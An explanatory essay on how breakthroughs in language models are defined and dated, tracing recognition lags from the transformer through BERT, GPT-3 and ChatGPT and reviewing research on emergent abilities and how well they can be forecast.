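# Dating breakthroughs in language models and forecasting the next ones

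## What counts as a breakthrough, and which date it gets

Large language models are the computer systems that read and write text in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers, companies and journalists usually tell the history of these models as a series of breakthroughs, but they disagree about which advances count. They also often date the same advance months or years apart, because some use the day a paper came out and others use the day the public noticed. Anyone who wants to forecast the next breakthrough first has to decide what counts as one and how to date it.

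### How developers make and test a language model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave "chocolate" a 50% chance and 3.0 if it gave 5%. The average penalty over text that was not in the training data is the model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model.

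The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful answers or actions. The model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant in this stage. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Opinions differ on how much each stage contributes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the many later techniques in *Perplexity and Intelligence* mostly as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from prediction.

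The split matters for dating because an advance in one stage may not show up in a measure of the other. OpenAI published the loss of its base models in November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart. He attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to later training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone who tracked only the loss would have seen very little progress between 2023 and late 2025.

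Most outsiders watch benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each one can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, two strong models can both score close to 100% on an easy test. Most benchmarks reach that ceiling within years or even months of their introduction.

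Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues write it as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take α = 1. A model three units below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 5%. As models improve by one unit at a time, the score goes to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The capability gains are all equal, yet the middle steps add 23 percentage points each and the outer ones only seven. So a leap on one test may mean no more than that models have reached the steep part of its curve.

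Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, which put all of them on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index avoids the floor and the ceiling, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model. Its units also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, so although a model at 150 ranks above one at 140, the ten points between them may not represent the same improvement as the ten between 130 and 140.

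### A method, a model or a use

People apply the word "breakthrough" to a new method, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all later language models adopted. They also apply it to a model, such as GPT-4, that performs much better than its predecessors, whether or not anyone outside the company knows why. GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. Claude 3 Opus overtook it by about a third of a point.

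Another kind of breakthrough is a use that starts to work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software on its own. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests that AI contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't separate the flaws found by AI from the rest.

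People who disagree about when a breakthrough happened are often dating different events, such as the introduction of a method, a jump in a capability index, or the point when a use became practical. These can come years apart. A method may not help much until models are large enough, and a use may become practical after a modest gain in reliability that barely changes an index.

### Level shifts, slope changes and the size of a jump

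A model that performs much better can affect the trend in two ways. A level shift is a one-off jump after which progress continues at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. The invented scores below start out the same and diverge in year 4.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
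| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |

In year 4 the level shift looks like the bigger event. By year 5 the two series have the same score, and by year 7 the slope change is 20 points ahead and its lead is growing. A single advance can also produce both a level shift and a slope change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that a one-off jump plus a trend two to three times as steep best described reasoning models on three of four measures, though several smoother curves did nearly as well.

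A jump is easiest to grasp in years of earlier progress, which is the jump divided by the previous yearly gain. The level shift in the table is a jump of 30 points on a trend of 10 a year, so it equals three years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of sudden leaps in the history of technology, also subtracts the time that actually passed. In its example, a measure that had been gaining two units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

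Real cases are less tidy, mainly because someone has to choose the earlier trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the ECI in June 2024 with 130.0 points. In September OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, reached 136.6. Epoch AI puts the trend for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, which makes the jump equal to 1.1 years of progress. But that trend includes models that came out after o1-mini. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best score rose by only about 3 points a year, which makes the same jump equal to 2.2 years. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini's score is 133.0 to 138.0, so depending on the score and the trend used, the jump could equal anything from half a year to nearly three years. All of these figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires before it reports a discontinuity, although that threshold was meant for technologies with long histories and is probably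 a poor fit for a field this young.

### The dates one advance can have

At least six dates are defensible for a single advance:

- the day someone publishes the idea;
- the day a developer has a working model inside the company;
- the day the public can use it;
- the point at which specialists accept that it is a breakthrough;
- the point at which the wider public pays attention;
- the breakpoint, meaning the date at which a fitted trend line changes level or slope.

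Publication, release and public attention do not come in a fixed order. A company may release a model without ever publishing the idea behind it, and the public may notice a product that specialists no longer consider new.

The recognition lag is the time between an advance existing and a given group accepting it as a breakthrough, so each advance has a separate lag for each group of observers. These lags can differ even within a few months, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Partners in an Anthropic programme were using the model to find and fix flaws before the public could use it, so they had direct evidence of what it could do when everyone else had only an announcement.

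The internal date is the hardest to establish, because outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures and finds a breakpoint in February 2026, after which the loss fell about seven times as fast as before. OpenAI's staff could presumably watch this happen, but outsiders had to wait nine months, until OpenAI published the figures on 22 November. Companies sometimes never release the data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

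### Why a trend break shows only afterwards

Nobody can confirm a breakpoint on the day it occurs. Suppose a yearly score runs 100, 110, 120 and then 140. The last figure could reflect a level shift (a one-off bonus of ten points) or a slope change (a doubling of the yearly gain). The fifth year's score would help distinguish them, because a level shift leads to 150 and a slope change to 160. But if measurement error can move a score by five points in either direction, a score of 155 fits both, and the question stays open for another year.

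AI Impacts deals with this by keeping the old trend as its best guess after one surprising point and starting a new trend only after two in a row. Ho and colleagues tested how soon a quicker method detects an acceleration and how often it raises a false alarm. In artificial benchmark data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, their method took two to three months to detect the change with moderate noise. In artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five really contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, an alarm would be right only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

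In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked the question at about the earliest point when such a method could give any answer. A second difficulty was that Anthropic's capability index and Epoch AI's did not match. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while high-level mathematics drives Epoch AI's.

Waiting for more data does not produce an agreed date either. In the real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, just under the doubling they required for a detection, with a breakpoint in April 2024. They published this in December 2025, 20 months later. The breakpoint is also five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the most popular explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI dates a similar acceleration to October 2024, using METR's time horizon, which measures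 the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Most likely, all these dates refer to one change, and a fitted breakpoint has an error of at least several months.

The estimate can also move when no model has changed. METR added tasks to its test suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and although most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, the trend looked slightly different. One company's models can also change the trend at the frontier, which is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a running thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 break in the ECI was really a break in the trend for OpenAI's models, and that the trend for Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025.

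A forecaster has to choose among these dates before calculating anything. If the forecast uses the spacing of past breakthroughs, dating one advance by its paper and the next by the public's reaction adds the later advance's entire recognition lag to the gap. If it extends a trend line, the breakpoint determines which models count towards the current rate. If it uses the time elapsed since the last breakthrough, counting from the paper can make that time years longer than counting from the day the public noticed.

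## From the transformer to ChatGPT: recognition spread over five years

The network design behind ChatGPT was more than five years old when the public noticed it. By then researchers had released BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each of which convinced a different group of people that something important had happened. Much of the evidence about their reactions comes from *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in April 2025. It draws on interviews with 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the academic field of getting computers to handle human language.

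### The transformer and BERT

Before 2017 the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot process the words of a sentence in parallel. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept only attention, which earlier systems had mostly used as an add-on. Their network, the transformer, computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. To process a word, it compares that word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

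Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function produces the weights. In "the dog chased the ball until it got tired", a trained network might put a large weight on "dog" when processing "it". The comparisons for all the words can run at the same time, which makes training much faster.

The transformer scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. It beat the previous best by two points after training for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. For English to French, it beat the strongest earlier system by half a point with about a fiftieth of the computation. These results were excellent, but they were about translation, and Vaswani and colleagues made modest claims for them.

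Five researchers told Quanta Magazine how they or their colleagues received the transformer paper, and only one remembers any excitement. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard one of the inventors present the design at a Google workshop, where the audience's main takeaway was "This is all just hacks." Thomas McCoy's research team decided transformers were "a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford missed the paper, and thinks even a careful reader could hardly have told what it would lead to. Nazneen Rajani, then a doctoral student, remembers students in her reading group calling it a turning point while their professor, Ray Mooney, shrugged. Mooney agrees he didn't see it as an immediate breakthrough.

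Google's BERT changed many of these minds in October 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens in a large body of text, hid most of them, and trained a transformer to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Other researchers could then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of one task, in at most an hour on a single specialised chip. Fine-tuned this way, the same model set records on eleven tasks. OpenAI had already built a similar model, GPT, that read only from left to right. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT 72.8. A version of BERT no larger than GPT kept more than half of that lead, so size alone does not explain it.

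The computational linguist Sam Bowman had helped create GLUE only six months earlier. The best system then scored 69 out of 100, and Bowman and his co-authors judged that current methods could not solve the benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* reported this in October 2019 and credited BERT with a revolution. Neatorama and the Genetic Literacy Project published extracts.

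BERT's value was easy to see because researchers could download the model and try it on their own problems. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalls that people abandoned many projects when BERT came out. By 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT and 27% cited the transformer paper (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*). But the field had accepted BERT only as a better way to do its existing tasks. Bowman remembers people generally assuming that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new ideas.

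### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's next two models tested that assumption. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 as a direct scale-up of GPT, with over ten times the training data and parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Surprisingly, it could summarise an article or answer questions about it without fine-tuning, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. VentureBeat reported that it set records on seven of eight benchmarks. Specialised systems were still far better at translation and summarisation, and only about half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics were reasonable. It also sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

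OpenAI withheld the full model at first because it feared misuse, so few outsiders could test it. In a thread on the forum MetaFilter that day, one commenter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea". Enthusiasts thought GPT-2 was important because it lacked a new idea, which meant that size alone could bring new abilities. Academic researchers seem to have paid less attention. GPT-2 barely comes up in the oral history, and the one person who mentions it by name, Yejin Choi, says its commonsense knowledge was "no good".

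In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) then scaled up the same basic approach by another factor of more than 100, to the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3. They concentrated on learning from examples in the prompt. A user types a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. On the quiz TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure was a record, even compared with models fine-tuned for the task. On CoQA, which tests answers to a series of questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any examples. GPT-3 still struggled with tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

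Sources differ even on when GPT-3 arrived. The paper came out on 28 May 2020, but Quanta's oral history gives June and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives July. The later dates probably reflect when OpenAI let selected outsiders use the model over the internet and their results began to circulate.

Those early users often changed their minds within a few sessions. Potts set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick, but after giving it logic questions he conceded that it was "much more than a party trick". Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried tasks from his former students' dissertations and concluded that he could redo five years of work in about a month, which he calls a "career-existential crisis". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a workshop report written at the time, in February 2021,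 records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

Others thought GPT-3 was impressive but hardly a subject for science, because OpenAI kept the model private and charged for access. Anna Rogers, who had been considering a new benchmark, dropped the idea because testing GPT-3 felt like "product testing for free".

### The dispute over what GPT-3 showed

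Within days of the paper's release, the blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote a post titled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist (2020) first complained that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown what larger transformers could do when few people knew, but by 2020 everyone knew.

The other complaints concerned learning from examples. On one set of benchmarks, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples added little. Brown and colleagues gave the model 50 solved problems before each arithmetic question, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach that the first 49 had not. If the model already knew how to add, it didn't need any of the solved problems. Smaller fine-tuned models also still outperformed it on most tasks, so anyone with a practical problem would do better to spend a few days labelling data. But nostalgebraist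 praised one experiment, in which GPT-3 used made-up words correctly in all six attempts, and was puzzled that the paper gave it so little space.

Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 went well past that and the trend continued, so Gwern saw no obvious reason to stop. Training had cost roughly $5 million, which is little for a government or a large company, and the design was an old one with known, fixable flaws. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples had come from training a larger network on more text, without anyone designing it, so still larger networks might bring other unplanned abilities.

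The two writers agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both thought standard benchmarks missed the most interesting things GPT-3 could do, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen at larger sizes. On individual tasks, nostalgebraist saw many curves that had flattened out below the level of fine-tuned models. A commenter on the post saw sudden improvements in some of the same graphs, which nostalgebraist attributed to noise. Another reader said the paper had raised their confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up, because it had tested a familiar prediction.

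Gwern was right about the value of further scaling. In a later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable in 2020. Nostalgebraist also admitted having wrongly assumed that nobody would rely on prompting in practice, and having been completely surprised when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3. A further post, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast failed, although later models improved through new training methods as well as size.

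It is hard to say which view was more common in 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern calls disappointment the consensus. On the forum LessWrong, however, the critical post received many downvotes, and in the most popular reply, a commenter treated the scaling prediction as confirmed. McCoy recalls that "everyone had just read" the GPT-3 paper, while Gwern wrote at the time that it had attracted almost no attention. Both may be accurate, since they moved in different circles and McCoy may be thinking of later in the year. The paper won a best-paper award about six months after it appeared.

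The best evidence on the field as a whole is a survey from May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and five months before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found respondents split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems.

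### Why ChatGPT reached everyone else

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a modest technical step from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained further to follow instructions. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web page.

ChatGPT's convenience probably mattered more than the improvement in the model. Potts and Callison-Burch had changed their minds in 2020 by trying GPT-3 on problems they knew well. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, remembers that GPT-3 was like a secret and that he could amaze people just by bringing them to his laptop. ChatGPT let anyone have that experience, without programming or carefully chosen examples. Callison-Burch says he was prepared for ChatGPT because he had already had the same experience with GPT-3. This explanation is hard to test, though, because the better model and the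 easier interface arrived together. Gwern had predicted in May 2022 that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to offer such models directly. He thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw the reaction to ChatGPT, and that the public might have needed GPT-4 to convince it.

Public attention then put pressure on the researchers who had held out. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls someone at a major NLP conference that December asking whether it would be the last. At the AI company Hugging Face, Rajani's manager told her that the company had dismissed part of the research team and that the rest would now train language models. Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the technology, counted only five workdays without media contact between January and June 2023. The abstract of *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig et al., 2024) still describes many NLP researchers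 as being in an existential crisis because of ChatGPT and similar systems.

Gururaja and colleagues happened to be interviewing researchers during this period. Between November 2022 and May 2023, they spoke to 26 people for about an hour each about how the field had changed during their careers. They asked about "paradigm shifts" and the years they occurred, but did not define the term. Participants described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a key paper, many researchers apply the new method to every task they can find. When the easy results run out, they look for the method's flaws and for alternatives, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

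Even in the months around ChatGPT's release, the expert participants agreed that their field was changing but disagreed about which advance had changed it and where the latest models fitted in. Several called prompting a paradigm shift or a promising direction, but most thought people were working on it instead of on something more fundamental. A minority argued that scaling was producing surprising new abilities, while others saw it as an obvious recipe that mainly needed money.

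### The lag for each group

The table counts from both the transformer paper and the GPT-3 paper. The dates are approximate.

| Group | What convinced them | When | Months after the transformer paper | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few students | The transformer paper | Summer 2017 | 0–3 | – |
| Many NLP researchers | BERT | From October 2018 | 16 or more | – |
| Enthusiasts for scale | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | February 2019 to May 2020 | 20–35 | 0 |
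| Researchers with early access to GPT-3 | Their own tests | From mid-2020 | 36 or more | 1 or more |
| Much of the rest of the field | ChatGPT and the reaction to it | December 2022 | 66 | 31 |
| The general public | ChatGPT | From 30 November 2022 | 65 | 30 |

These groups recognised different things. Those who accepted BERT in 2018 accepted it as a useful tool, and many of them still doubted in 2022 that scaling would go much further. A large part of the field was convinced no earlier than the general public. Some researchers were never convinced. In 2025 Rogers still saw no paradigm shift, because the principle of learning from large amounts of text was not new, and Bender called the turn to chatbots a dead end.

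Several entries rest on memories that were between two and eight years old when Quanta collected them, and people tend to remember having foreseen what later happened. Gwern was already complaining in 2022 about researchers who said they had predicted GPT-3's success all along. Memories of having been wrong, such as Potts's party trick or McCoy's flash in the pan, deserve more trust because they don't flatter the speaker. The evidence is also selective. Quanta edited its interviews for length and clarity, and only 4% of the participants in the study by Gururaja and colleagues worked outside the United States. That study also required participants to have at least three publications, which excluded most beginners and people who had given up on the field early.

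The dated records that exist support part of what people remember. Bowman told Quanta in 2019 that BERT's score had been the "oh, crap" moment, so he was already describing his alarm that year. ArtsJournal's *Can Computers Really Learn How To Understand What They Read?* (2019) highlighted the line. Nothing in the published extracts supports his recollection that he also saw scale as the main driver in those years. The evidence is thinnest for the transformer. Mooney confirms that he was unmoved in 2017, but the shortest lag in the table depends on Rajani's memory of what a few students said in one reading group.

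## Sudden jumps in test scores as models grew

In 2020 nostalgebraist dismissed the apparent jumps in GPT-3's graphs as noise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar jumps and argued that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. A sudden jump would give a breakthrough an obvious date, but it would also make the next breakthrough very hard to forecast.

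### Where scores left chance level

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Scores stay close to the level expected from random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. The table gives some of their examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Task | Model family | Parameters at which scores left chance | Training compute |
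|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

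Results on the Word in Context test show how badly a forecast could go wrong. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training task was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that read in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which read only from left to right like GPT-3, still saw its score jump between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

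### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation for many of these cases. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number, and the answer counts only if every digit is right. If each digit is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

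| Chance that each digit is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong digits | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the score barely rises until the model gets about 80% of digits right. As accuracy per digit increases from 80% to 95%, the score rises from 11% to 60%. A short test makes the early gains even harder to see. At 60% accuracy per digit, the model gets about six answers in a thousand right, so it will more likely than not score zero on a test with 100 questions.

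Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but GPT-3 behaved roughly as the formula predicts. They asked four sizes of the model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear abruptly on the longer answers. When they counted how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they tested more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact answers.

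"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed emergent abilities came. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claims, although that would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those metrics anyway. With about 40 metrics and ten model families, BIG-Bench offers nearly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance. The paper also produced a jump deliberately, using small networks trained to copy images. Their average error fell smoothly as they grew, but an ability seemed to emerge when the paper counted only the copies whose error was below a cutoff.

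Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were assigning more probability to the correct answer while their scores were still at chance. But they did not think scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where small errors can't compound over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, but they replied that multiple choice has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability.

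### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues made the most direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared scores on 12 benchmarks with each model's pretraining loss instead of its size.

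Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the two exams when they used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option.

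Du and colleagues also objected to one of the smooth measures in the mirage paper, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Lower scores are better. A model that always puts 100% on option A of a four-option question scores 1.5 on average, and one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The score can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 without the model learning anything about the questions. They think this accounts for some of the smooth curves, although they had to guess how the mirage paper scaled its scores.

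These results fit a threshold better than a sudden jump, because scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. That figure doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. An outsider therefore can't tell from a company's published loss what its model can do.

Luck in training can also produce a jump. Each training run starts from random numbers, and developers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but someone training only one model at each size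 could have seen a sudden jump.

Zhao and colleagues found the same two clusters on MMLU when they retrained a model with half a billion parameters 80 times, partly re-randomising it each time. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of loss. A model three times as large reached at least roughly chance level every time. However, the failing runs had mostly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this jump had little to do with knowledge of the 57 subjects. It is also unclear whether full-scale training runs show such clusters, because repeating them dozens of times would cost far too much.

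Even a jump that comes entirely from how a test is scored may matter to users. A phone number with one wrong digit, for example, is useless. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* about practical and policy questions, where the measure people care about may be inherently all-or-nothing.

### Predicting a jump in advance

Forecasting is much easier once some models have left chance level, because there is a curve to extend. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 training runs and 12 benchmarks. Their formula is

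−log(score) = A / C^α,

where C is the training compute and A and α are constants that they fitted for each benchmark, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. If α is about 0.3, ten times as much compute halves the right-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. A score of 0.4% would then go to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with each further factor of ten. This is another S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle.

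For models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the ones used for fitting, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on school mathematics. But Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those runs were too noisy. So they showed that scores are predictable after an ability has started to appear, while Wei and colleagues were worried about predicting abilities before they appear.

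*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices. The Apple result probably looks more orderly partly because it comes from popular benchmarks and one consistent set of models.

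Snell and colleagues tried the harder problem of predicting a jump while every available model still scores at chance. They fine-tuned such models on examples of the task, which made the ability appear at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extrapolated it to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

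On four benchmarks where the threshold loss was already known, the method's prediction was within 0.1 of it. In the best cases, the method worked with models trained using a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. That would give a year's warning if developers quadrupled their compute every year, and two years' warning if they doubled it. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it beforehand.

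The most precise forecasts so far concern tiny models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a model would learn induction, the ability to continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms inside the network first. In 30 runs that differed only in their random start, induction appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the component gave a median of 975 steps' warning. Howe used half of these runs to set forecast ranges 300 steps wide. Induction appeared within the forecast range in all 15 other runs and in 19 of 20 runs in two new set-ups. A rule based on the loss gave only about 50 steps' warning.

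In an artificial language where looking back one token was useful for its own sake, the warning sign raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Combining it with a measure of the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. This approach works only if researchers know which component to look for, and they probably don't for most abilities that people would call breakthroughs.

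As of late 2026, researchers can predict some abilities but not abilities in general. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that better metrics reduce irregular behaviour without eliminating it. They rely on a finding that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal abilities, even when nobody can tell in advance what those abilities will be. A developer could therefore forecast its next model's loss correctly and still be surprised by what the model can do. Forecasting the loss from small models also takes care. In their experiments, the expected trend was invisible when they tried four combinations of training settings at each model size, and it was accurate only when they tried 256.

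### Model size and calendar time

These curves plot scores against model scale, not dates. OpenAI published the small and large versions of GPT-3 in the same paper, so the models on either side of the jump in three-digit arithmetic have the same date. Judging by publication dates, the ability appeared sometime in the 15 months between GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2.

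How sudden a jump looks over time depends heavily on which models companies release. Suppose a developer's first model gets each digit of an answer right 50% of the time, and this rate rises by ten percentage points a year. If the developer releases every model, the public sees scores on ten-digit answers of 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35% in successive years. If it releases only the second and fifth models, the public score jumps from 0.6% to 35% in one day, although the company's progress was the same.

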